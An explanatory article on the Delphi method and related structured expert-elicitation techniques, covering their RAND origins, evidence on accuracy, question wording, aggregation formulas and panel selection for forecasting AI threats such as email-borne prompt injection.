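# The Delphi Method and Organisations' Internal Exercises in Forecasting AI Threats

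## What expert panels and internal exercises are

Expert panels and internal exercises are two ways to anticipate dangers for which good data do not exist. An expert panel is a group of specialists who estimate an unknown quantity, such as the number of attacks in the coming year or the chance that a safeguard fails. If the organisers follow fixed steps in collecting and combining the estimates, the procedure is called structured expert elicitation. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. An internal exercise is a planned session or survey in which an organisation's own people examine what could go wrong with its plans, systems or assumptions. Researchers, governments and companies apply both methods to threats from artificial intelligence (AI).

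### Why AI threats are hard to forecast

An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down next year starts from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. With millions of houses and decades of claims, the base rate provides most of the estimate. Many AI threats have no such record, or one only a few years long, and a short record without incidents rules out little. Suppose that some kind of AI-enabled attack had a 45% chance of happening in any given year. Five years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05), so an analyst who saw no attacks in that time could only just rule out even a rate that high.

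Where records do exist, they soon become outdated because developers release more capable models every few months. Last year's count of voice-cloning frauds, for example, reflects what criminals could do with last year's tools.

Attackers and defenders also react to each other, and sometimes to the forecast itself. A bank warned about cloned voices may stop accepting instructions by telephone. Criminals may then give up, or move to a bank that has not changed its rules. Anyone forecasting the losses therefore has to guess what both sides will decide.

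In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969), one of the technique's inventors, divided what reaches a decision-maker into three kinds: knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, the broad middle. He thought that procedures for handling knowledge were in reasonable order but that almost none existed for opinion, and he wanted Delphi to help there. He wrote that it "is hard to say" how useful "refined speculation" is to a decision-maker. Among AI threats, the number of fraud gangs that will use language models next year is a matter of opinion in Dalkey's sense, while the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century is much closer to speculation, even when a careful procedure is used to estimate it.

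### How Delphi began

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had a similar shortage of data in the early Cold War, since there had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. Its researchers had already tried combining the daily tips of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked against the results within 24 hours. Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer then wanted to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production, which could not be checked in this way. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between.

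The panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of targets, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. As Mukherjee recounts in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (2017), they estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs, roughly the size of those dropped on Japan, would cut American munitions output by three quarters. Each received production figures and the locations of targets. They answered five times, a week apart. In the first round the estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, with a median of 200. In the fifth they ran from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. The highest estimate fell from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

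The work stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, which dates the original report to November 1951. Dalkey dated the introduction of repeated rounds with feedback to 1953, so it is uncertain exactly when the method began.

Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the seven experts may have converged on a good estimate or a bad one. Mukherjee adds that they could have talked to one another in the week between rounds, which would have undone the anonymity. In *Delphi*, a conference paper on the method, Dalkey (1967) counted the outline of a model of strategic bombing among the exercise's most valuable by-products. The experts' reasons had shown which steps and quantities their totals depended on, and the researchers later worked out the model in detail.

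### The four features, and what each is for

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of the research, Rowe and Wright (2001) hold that a procedure must have four features to count as Delphi: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Each feature addresses a problem that arises when committees meet in person.

Delphi panellists answer anonymously to keep the most talkative person from dominating the group. Dalkey pointed to studies in which the most talkative member strongly influenced or even determined the group's opinion, although success in swaying the group did not correlate significantly with competence in the problem. Panellists therefore fill in a questionnaire in private, and the facilitator, who runs the procedure, passes on their answers without names, so that a junior analyst's estimate carries the same weight as a general's.

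Repeated rounds of questionnaires let panellists change their minds without the embarrassment of dropping a figure they have defended in front of colleagues. For example, a panellist can lower an estimate from 5,000 bombs to 360 between two rounds.

Committees also produce a lot of what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk that is irrelevant or redundant, or that has more to do with the interests of a member or department than with the problem. With controlled feedback, panellists see only what the facilitator sends them between rounds, usually the median, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and some of the reasons. However, a facilitator who summarises badly, or with a preferred answer in mind, steers the whole panel.

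The statistical summary removes the pressure to compromise, because the group's answer is the median or mean of the final-round estimates and panellists don't have to agree. By 1967 Dalkey was describing a spread of opinions in the last round as the normal outcome, although Delphi has a reputation for producing consensus, to which the 1963 paper contributed.

In the classical Delphi method, as Rowe and Wright describe it, the first round has no set questions. Panellists say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. In the second round, panellists give numerical estimates. From the third round on, they see the group's median and quartiles and may revise their estimates, and the facilitator can ask anyone whose figure lies outside the middle half of the estimates to explain it. Polling ends when the answers stop changing. Most later studies skip the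 open first round, which saves time but removes the panel's only chance to tell the organisers that they are asking about the wrong issues.

### Why convergence is not accuracy

Estimates almost always converge over the rounds, but they may not be converging on the truth. In an early RAND experiment, which Dalkey reported in 1967, twenty-three people answered twenty factual questions of the kind an almanac can settle, saw feedback, and answered again. Eleven others answered the same questions and then reconsidered their answers without feedback. On all but two questions, the second group converged about as much as the first, and its answers were as accurate. Much of the convergence therefore seems to have come from reconsidering the answers rather than from the feedback.

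RAND's larger series of experiments in 1968 produced results more favourable to the method. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 university students gave some 13,000 answers to about 350 questions. Dalkey found that face-to-face discussion more often made the group's estimate worse, while anonymous feedback more often made it better. The questions again had known answers, however, and answering them as a student is quite different from judging, as an expert, an attack that has never happened.

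The harshest criticism also came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that only first-round answers are independent judgements. Once panellists have seen how the others replied, their later answers depend on one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. He considered conventional Delphi unreliable and unvalidated, and recommended that institutions stop using it until experiments had validated it. In later experiments counted by Rowe and Wright, Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Against the plain average of estimates from people who never interact, Delphi won twelve comparisons, lost two and tied two. The case for anonymous estimates over a meeting is therefore fairly good. These results don't resolve Sackman's objection about independence, however, and the range of 167 to 360 bombs is best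 read as the spread of seven opinions, with no stated probability that the true number lay inside it.

### Variants

In their handbook *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) chose a broad definition of Delphi that covers almost any method of structuring a group's communication so that the group can deal with a complex problem. Several procedures now go by the name Delphi or resemble it.

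In a forecasting Delphi, experts estimate dates, quantities or probabilities, as in the long-range study of science and technology that made the method famous in 1964. In a policy Delphi, panellists rate how desirable and feasible various options are and argue for and against them, and the organisers want to see the disagreements more than a single answer. A real-time Delphi replaces separate rounds with a website that displays the group's current answers and lets panellists revise their own at any time. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion between them, and does not require consensus. In the classical model, a different kind of structured elicitation developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

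### Internal exercises

Internal exercises draw on people who know the organisation, such as those who run its servers, write its contracts or answer the telephone when something breaks. Few outside experts could say which of these operations would fail first. The main forms are the premortem, the tabletop exercise and the staff survey. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss an unfolding scenario with a facilitator and decide, role by role, how to respond. A staff survey collects worries from people who might not voice them in a meeting. Some organisations also run red-team exercises, in which staff play the attacker against their own systems.

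Internal exercises also have a precursor at RAND, where researchers played war games alongside their questionnaires. *Our Future History*, from the Institute for the Future, the forecasting organisation Helmer co-founded in 1968, quotes his 1967 argument for such games. Helmer wrote that a specialist who has to play against an intelligent opponent in a simulated conflict must consider many aspects of the situation that would not normally influence an expert's opinion.

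### Three separate jobs

People confuse expert panels and internal exercises because they use both terms for three different tasks: finding threats, estimating how likely they are, and preparing to respond. For example, a company that plans to let an AI system read and answer customers' email might hold a premortem, in which participants assume that the plan has failed and explain why. An engineer writes that a customer could hide instructions in a message and make the system send out other people's account details. The company has now found a threat, but it doesn't yet know how likely that threat is, because participants were told to assume failure and can easily write a vivid story about a rare event or a common one.

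The company could ask a panel to estimate the chance of at least one such leak within twelve months. The estimate would help it decide whether to launch, but the panel will not identify a danger that the questionnaire leaves out unless the organisers kept an open first round. To work out how to respond to a leak, the company needs a tabletop exercise, in which it may discover that the only employee who can switch the system off is away. Because the facilitator decides that the scenario happens, how well the session goes is not evidence of how likely the threat is.

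Confusing these jobs does practical harm. A manager may treat a workshop's long list of threats as a risk assessment, although nobody has estimated the probability of any of them, or may treat a precise probability as a sign that the organisation is ready.

### How to score a forecast

Only the middle job produces numbers that forecasters can later check against events. A single outcome can't prove a probability strictly between 0 and 1 right or wrong, so forecasters look at many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen.

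The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

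A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The average over many questions is better evidence. Suppose a panel considers 100 possible incidents and ten of them occur. A forecaster who gave every incident a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.09. One who gave 50% to twenty incidents, including all ten that occurred, and 0% to the other eighty is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.05, because those forecasts partly separated the incidents that occurred from those that didn't.

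A third forecaster, who said 1% for everything, has an average Brier score of 0.098. That is barely worse than the first forecaster's score, although the third understated the danger tenfold. For rare and severe threats, the average Brier score can thus hide the error that matters most. A calibration check would expose it by showing that one in ten of the "1%" events came true.

Forecasts can be scored only once their outcomes are known. A racing tipster can collect a hundred outcomes in a few weeks, whereas a panel that estimates AI-enabled attacks for 2030 has to wait years for its first. Organisers who want scores sooner also have to include shorter-range questions on the same subject.

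## Writing the questions, running the rounds and combining the answers

Organisers can score a forecast only if it is clear afterwards whether the event happened, so a Delphi exercise begins with wording the questions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, allow two weeks to four months for preparation, depending on how well the organisers have defined the problem. Questioning one panel on up to 20 or 30 items takes another two to six weeks.

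### Writing the questions

Suppose the company from the last section, which fears that its AI email system could leak customers' account details, asks a panel, "How likely is a serious leak?" One panellist may think of a single misdirected reply and another of ten thousand stolen records, so the average of their answers will not estimate the probability of either event. A usable question has a defined event, a period and a threshold, as in "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will there be at least one incident in which hidden instructions make the system send the account details of 100 or more customers to outsiders?" The organisers also have to decide who will settle the answer and when, because the company may not discover a December leak until March.

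Panellists also need to know what to assume. One may answer 5%, assuming staff will check every reply before it goes out, and another 40%, assuming nobody will. The organisers should state the conditions, such as the launch date and the safeguards in place. If they want to know how much the checks help, they can ask the question twice, once with staff checking replies and once without. Only the version that matches what the company does can later be checked against events.

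Numerical predictions help for the same reason. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase some kind of damage is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of a tenfold increase.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question specified that this meant letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. Rowe and Wright prefer the fuller wording because everyone then answers the same question, but they object to "radicals", which may provoke an emotional reply. The words "rogue" and "catastrophic" carry the same risk in a question about AI. Rowe and Wright also recommend stating both sides of an outcome, because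 people choose differently when they read that 60% will survive than when they read that 40% will die. Irrelevant details should be left out, because respondents tend to assume that everything in the question matters.

Where similar cases exist, it is better to ask for a frequency than a probability, for example, "Of 100 companies that run such a system for a year, how many will have a leak?" People who think about a single case tend to dwell on what makes it special. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. In another, students were overconfident about their individual quiz answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. This advice is hardest to follow for threats without precedent, because there are no similar cases to count.

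Organisers can also check whether a panellist's probabilities are consistent. The chance of a leak and the chance of no leak should add up to 100%, and most people's answers do. When the list of mutually exclusive outcomes is longer, more people give probabilities that total over 100%, and the excess is larger. Rowe and Wright recommend showing panellists the inconsistency and letting them resolve it themselves.

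The next step is a pilot test. Hemming and colleagues recommend having at least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft for ambiguity and for questions beyond the panel's knowledge. The person who will use the answers should read it too, because a clear question may still be useless for their decision. Many organisers have skipped this work. In *Delphi Critique*, Sackman compared conventional Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments and concluded that it fell short of many of them.

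### Running the first round

The first round should capture what each panellist thinks before hearing from the others. Hemming and colleagues begin with a meeting, usually a conference call, where the organisers explain the purpose and go through the wording of the questions. From then until the first estimates are in, panellists may consult any document and any outsider, but not one another. Practice questions that resolve within days, such as weather forecasts, can help panellists get used to giving numbers.

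Panellists who receive a briefing pack with the questions may anchor on it, meaning that they start from a figure in the pack and adjust too little. For example, if the company's briefing mentions that 3% of a competitor's customers lost data last year, many answers will probably be near 3% even if the two systems have little in common. Hemming and colleagues therefore hold back background material until after the first round. However, a mixed panel may need some explanation to answer at all. Vicente Oliva (2026) accepts this in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred policy Delphi studies, but warns that briefings can become indoctrination and asks organisers to justify and document whatever they send.

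Each panellist returns an estimate and the reasons for it. The analyst then checks the replies for mistakes, which are common. Someone who enters 0.2 on a percentage scale may mean 0.2% or 20%, and the only safe way to find out is to ask. The analyst keeps an extreme answer if it was deliberate, because the panellist may know something the others don't.

### Feedback and revision

In Delphi experiments, panellists have often received only the group's mean or median between rounds. In some experiments, this feedback did not help, or even made estimates worse than those of people who simply answered twice. A plausible reason is that a panellist who said 40% and learns that the median is 10% knows that the others disagree but not why.

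In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared people who received only averages, people who received only reasons, and people who answered again without feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who received reasons. They changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Those who saw averages made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend showing the mean or median together with every panellist's reasons. In the classical procedure, only people with outlying estimates explain themselves, but two panellists who both say 10% may have quite different reasons, one of which may be wrong.

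The facilitator should withhold names, job titles and anything else that would identify who made each estimate. Hemming and colleagues label each estimate with a codename so that panellists can find their own on the chart. The organisers should also keep their opinions and hopes to themselves, since panellists who know that a launch date has already been announced may feel they know which answer the organisers want.

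Panellists then answer again in private, and may keep their first estimates. According to one theory, accuracy improves because the better informed hold firm while the less informed move towards the group's average, which shifts the average towards the better-informed panellists' estimates. Rowe and Wright found some support for this in their 1996 experiment, where panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed less afterwards. The mechanism needs some panellists who know more than the rest, and it works badly if those who hold firm are merely stubborn.

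### When to stop

Organisers can stop the rounds when the panel agrees or when its answers stop changing. Many studies use agreement, but researchers differ on how much is enough. Vicente Oliva found thresholds ranging from 51% of the panel to 75 or 80%. Some researchers want organisers to set the threshold while designing the study, although she notes that choosing it after the first round is often more convenient. Choosing it then is also riskier, because organisers who have seen the answers can pick a threshold that those answers will meet.

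For forecasts, stability is a better stopping rule than consensus. Suppose half of a panel says 5% and the other half 50%, and neither half moves after reading the other's reasons. The panel has finished its work, and its result is the split. Another round might produce a compromise of 25%, which nobody had believed. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to hold extra rounds to try to force consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

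There is little research on how many rounds a Delphi exercise needs. One experiment found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, and another found that accuracy rose until the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright conclude that three structured rounds are generally enough, partly because some panellists drop out after each one. A practical rule, written down in advance, might be to stop when the median moves by less than two percentage points between rounds and the quartiles by less than five, or after the third round at the latest.

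### The IDEA protocol

In the "investigate" step of the IDEA protocol, panellists study the questions and answer alone. For a quantity, such as the number of companies out of 100 that will have a leak, Hemming and colleagues have them answer four questions in a fixed order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
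4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

The best guess comes third because people who start with it tend to stay too close to it. If they begin with the extremes, they have to think of reasons why the value might be very low or very high. The word "realistically" discourages useless bounds such as 0 and 100. The answer to the fourth question should normally be between 50% and 100%, since anyone who answers below 50% believes the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it. If an expert gives ten ranges with 70% confidence each, about seven of them should contain the true value.

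Because experts choose different confidence levels, their ranges are not comparable until the analyst has rescaled them to a common level, typically 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, then

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert expects leaks at 15% of companies and is 70% confident that the figure lies between 5% and 35%. For a 90% interval, S/C is 90/70, or about 1.29. The lower bound becomes 15 − 10 × 1.29, or about 2%, and the upper bound becomes 15 + 20 × 1.29, or about 41%. If a bound falls below 0% or above 100%, the analyst sets it to that limit.

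This straight-line stretch is a convenience, and it can leave ranges too narrow. If an expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, going from 70% to 90% would mean multiplying the range's width by about 1.6, more than the formula does. Hemming and colleagues accept this because the formula is mainly for putting everyone's ranges on one chart for the discussion, where other methods make little visible difference. Experts who dislike their rescaled range can correct it in the second round. The guide lets experts choose their own confidence level instead of requiring a 90% range from the start, citing research in which experts were less overconfident when they chose the level and the analyst rescaled the range afterwards.

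The fourth question makes less sense for a single event, such as whether this company will have a leak in 2027. The best guess is already a probability, so panellists would have to say how probable it is that their probability is right, which most people find confusing. For single events, the protocol therefore uses only the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. The lowest and highest estimates serve mainly to make panellists consider the evidence on each side.

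In the "discuss" step, panellists see everyone's estimates under codenames and talk them over by email, conference call or in a workshop. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. In the "estimate" step, panellists answer again privately. In the "aggregate" step, the analyst combines these second answers by formula, leaving out anyone who quit after the first round.

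Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their estimates, including the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The median of the first-round answers would have been at most 0.50 without any discussion, so much of the improvement came from reducing one answer's effect on the mean.

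### Combining the answers

The formula for combining answers can matter as much as another round. Suppose five panellists put the chance of a leak from the email system in 2027 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 19.4%

The median is the middle estimate when they stand in order, here 10%.

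For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). A 20% chance becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The analyst then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = O / (1 + O)

The five estimates have odds of about 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is about 0.135, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%.

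A company that has decided to postpone the launch if the risk exceeds 15% would therefore postpone it if it used the mean, but go ahead if it used the median or the odds. High estimates strongly affect the mean, which would be 9.25% without the panellist who said 60%. This is useful if that panellist saw a flaw the others missed, but not if they misread the question. Extreme answers barely change the median, so using it limits the effect of blunders but also of well-founded warnings from a minority.

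The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to estimates near 0% or 100%. If the most optimistic panellist had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would have fallen only slightly, to 19.0%, but the estimate from the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 11.9% to 4.5%. A single answer of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero. For rare and severe threats, where panellists can easily differ by a factor of a hundred, this sensitivity is a serious weakness unless panellists give good reasons for their very low estimates.

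None of these formulas takes account of who has been right before. Cooke's classical model does, by way of test questions from the experts' own field. For each one the expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is

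I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where an empty bin contributes zero. With N questions, the calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I. In words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have had results at least this bad through bad luck.

Take two experts who each answer ten such questions. For the first, the truth falls into the four bins one, four, four and one times, which gives a C of about 0.83. The second is overconfident, and the truth falls outside the outer values six times out of ten, with counts of three, two, two and three. This expert's C is about 0.002. The model multiplies C by a second score, K, which is higher for experts with narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose C is below a cut-off α:

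wᵢ = Cᵢ × Kᵢ if Cᵢ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

combined estimate = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here pᵢ is expert i's estimate of the quantity the organisers want to know. Even if the second expert's K were twice the first's, the first expert would have more than 200 times the second's weight. If the first said 20% and the second 5%, the combined estimate would be 19.9%, compared with a plain mean of 12.5%.

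Such lopsided weights are less worrying because most experts are poorly calibrated. In 33 professional elicitations using Cooke's method after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a C below 0.05. Performance weights produced the best combined score in 26 of the 33 elicitations. This comparison favours performance weights because it tested them on the same questions used to set them, but they also beat equal weights when analysts set them on some questions and tested them on others.

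Rowe and Wright nevertheless recommend equal weights for Delphi, because organisers rarely have an objective record of each panellist's skill, and panellists' ratings of their own expertise have proved an unreliable substitute. Hemming has since worked out how to add Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol, and found that they sometimes improve the result. For AI threats, the difficulty is finding test questions close enough to the real one. An expert who is well calibrated about last year's phishing figures may not be well calibrated about an attack that nobody has yet attempted.

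When experts give ranges as well as best guesses, the organisers also have to choose how to combine the ranges. Hemming and colleagues average the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately, which is quick and easy to explain. They acknowledge that, in tests on 73 past elicitations, this did poorly compared with fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions. Murray and colleagues, who use the IDEA protocol for AI risks, fit distributions and draw random samples from them.

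The organisers should choose the formula for combining the estimates before they see them, or they may be tempted to pick the one with the most convenient result. They should also publish the individual estimates, because a reader who sees only a combined estimate of 10% cannot know that one panellist in five said 60%.

### What convergence looks like in the numbers

Suppose the five panellists now read one another's reasons and answer again.

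| | Estimates | Range | Mean | Median | By odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 5, 10, 20, 60% | 58 points | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Second round | 4, 6, 10, 15, 40% | 36 points | 15% | 10% | 11.4% |

The range has shrunk by more than a third, but the median is still 10%. If that estimate was far too low in the first round, it is still far too low in the second. In a report, the narrower range would look like progress and make a mistaken estimate seem more credible.

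Nobody can tell from these figures whether the mean moved in the right direction. If the leak happens, the mean's Brier score worsens from 0.65 to 0.72, and if it doesn't, the score improves from 0.04 to 0.02. The figures would be the same whether the panellist at 60% had learned of a safeguard or had merely grown tired of being the odd one out, and only the written reasons can show which it was.

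### Whether further rounds improve accuracy

Delphi beat the plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and lost to it in two, but this count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In five of the twelve, accuracy rose significantly over the rounds, but two of those five may report the same data. In another five, Delphi was more accurate most of the time, or its lead could have been due to chance.

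In the remaining two studies, it was better only under certain conditions. Neither result is encouraging for AI threats. One panel became more accurate about when an event would occur but not about whether it would, and for a new kind of attack the main question is often whether it will happen at all. In the other study, staff of a computing company and naval personnel improved over the rounds on questions from their own fields but got worse on questions outside them. Further rounds may therefore make forecasts less accurate if nobody has real expertise in the threat.

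Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counts two ties between Delphi and ordinary meetings, while their later summary counts one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. Having some structure therefore seems to matter more than using Delphi in particular.

Most of these experiments used students, almanac questions and feedback consisting only of averages. Rowe and Wright think this may understate what a proper Delphi can do, since students asked for a fact such as the diameter of Jupiter have few reasons to exchange. Research on the method has been slow to fill this gap. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* covers the method's first 60 years in peer-reviewed journals and lists 19,831 articles. Only 627 of them, or 3.2%, describe or examine the method itself or give guidance on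 it.

The developers of the IDEA protocol tested its discussion step under more realistic conditions, in a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants, in groups of about ten, forecast events such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Most of those who answered at least four questions had better average Brier scores and better calibration after the discussion than before it. This comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effects of any news that arrived between the rounds or of thinking again, which accounted for much of the convergence in Dalkey's early experiment. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, also found little or no correlation between how accurate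 participants were and how close their estimates came to 0% or 100%, so a group has little reason to defer to the member with the most extreme estimates.

Long-range forecasts are rarely checked because doing so takes so long. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté reviewed a Delphi after about 30 years and judged that it had called 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. That score is respectable but hard to interpret without a rival forecast, since someone who expected every trend of the day to continue might have done as well. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, also waited about 30 years to check 31 scenarios that fifty professionals had assessed in 1987. Kreling re-examined a 1969 Delphi in *Should we trust the oracle?* with the help of its original contributors. The Delphi's forecasts had been too optimistic, and many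 of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

All these tests used questions whose answers eventually became known, mostly about familiar kinds of events, such as the release of hostages or prisoners and the adoption of therapies. With an unprecedented AI attack, there may be no well-informed minority for the others to move towards, and the reasons that panellists exchange may all rest on the same untested assumption. The evidence supports having panellists exchange reasons and make a second private estimate, as a precaution against misunderstandings that takes little effort, but not trusting the second-round probability of an unprecedented event much more than the first-round one.

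### Signs that an exercise has gone wrong

Delphi was meant to prevent conformity, but panellists can feel pressure to move towards the group's median even when answers are anonymous. The sign of this is that estimates move towards the median while the written reasons stay the same or disappear. Organisers can ask everyone who changes an estimate to explain why. If the panel is large enough, they can also have a few members answer again without seeing any feedback, to see how much estimates would have moved anyway.

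Drop-out can make a panel appear to converge when nobody has changed their mind. If the panellist who said 60% leaves after the first round and the other four repeat their answers, the mean falls from 19.4% to 9.25% and the range from 58 points to 18. Organisers can correct for this by comparing the rounds using only the panellists who completed both, and by asking the others why they left. Researchers don't know whether those who leave are usually the worst forecasters or just the busiest people. According to Vicente Oliva, long questionnaires are a common cause of drop-out between rounds.

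When a question is ambiguous, the answers often form two clusters, and the panellists' reasons concern different events. For example, only half the panel may have counted leaks that staff caught before any harm was done. The organisers should then rewrite the question and collect new first estimates. If they keep the old estimates, the second round will show a large "revision" only because panellists are answering a different question.

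Leading feedback is the hardest failure for organisers to spot, because whoever writes the summary usually believes it is fair. Two warning signs are that panellists start to repeat the facilitator's phrases and that the summary gives much more space to the reasons on one side. The simplest protection is to circulate every panellist's reasons in full. If there are too many, someone with no stake in the result can write the summary, and the organisers can keep the original replies so that others can check it against them.

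## Choosing the panel, and how accurate past panels on AI have been

Good questions and careful feedback cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Organisers choose subject experts for their knowledge of a field, and superforecasters, who are usually generalists, for their record of accurate forecasts. They can also recruit insiders, who work for the organisation that builds or runs the system in question.

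### What each group knows, and how it tends to err

Take the company that wants an AI system to answer its customers' email. A security researcher on its panel would know how attackers hide instructions in messages and which defences have failed elsewhere. But someone who studies attacks all day may overestimate how often they happen, and few subject experts have had their forecasts scored. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. They still consider AI researchers among the best placed to make informed guesses, because these researchers know the technology and have watched it progress.

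A superforecaster would probably start by finding out how many similar companies had reported a leak, and adjust from there. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give that title to people who came in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the US intelligence tournament that began in 2011, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Most earned it on short-range political and economic questions, where predicting little change is often right, but that habit leads to mistakes when a technology improves quickly.

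Insiders know things that outsiders can't look up, such as whether staff really read the system's replies before they go out, or what an unreleased model can do. But they also have more at stake. An engineer who has spent a year preparing the launch has a reason to judge the risk small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

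However, it is hard to predict which way insiders will err. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, far sooner than the median expert on the study's panel did. Yet the industry professionals on that panel gave much the same forecasts as the economists, computer scientists and policy researchers.

Organisers of a mixed panel should publish each group's estimates separately, because the combined median depends on how many people from each group they happened to recruit.

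### Recruitment and self-selection

Superforecasters are the easiest to find, since the company Good Judgment keeps a pool of them. Organisers can pick insiders by role, including both those who designed the system and those who run it. Subject experts are harder to recruit, because nobody keeps a register of people who understand AI risks and the best-known ones are busy.

Organisers can advertise for experts, invite them, or do both. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the researchers contacted organisations and university departments and also published open calls. One call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members take the risk of human extinction unusually seriously. Analysts then screened hundreds of applicants for expertise. About 42% of the experts who took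 part had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues instead targeted people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. This makes a panel less dependent on who reads a particular forum, but it still depends on who accepts the invitation.

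Self-selection can change a panel's result a great deal. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 200 put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. The field's median is 1% and its mean is 4.8%. If half of the more worried group join a panel but only a tenth of the others do, the panel will have 100 members from the first group and 80 from the second, with a median of 20% and a mean of 11.6%. A larger panel would not help if the two groups still joined at the same rates.

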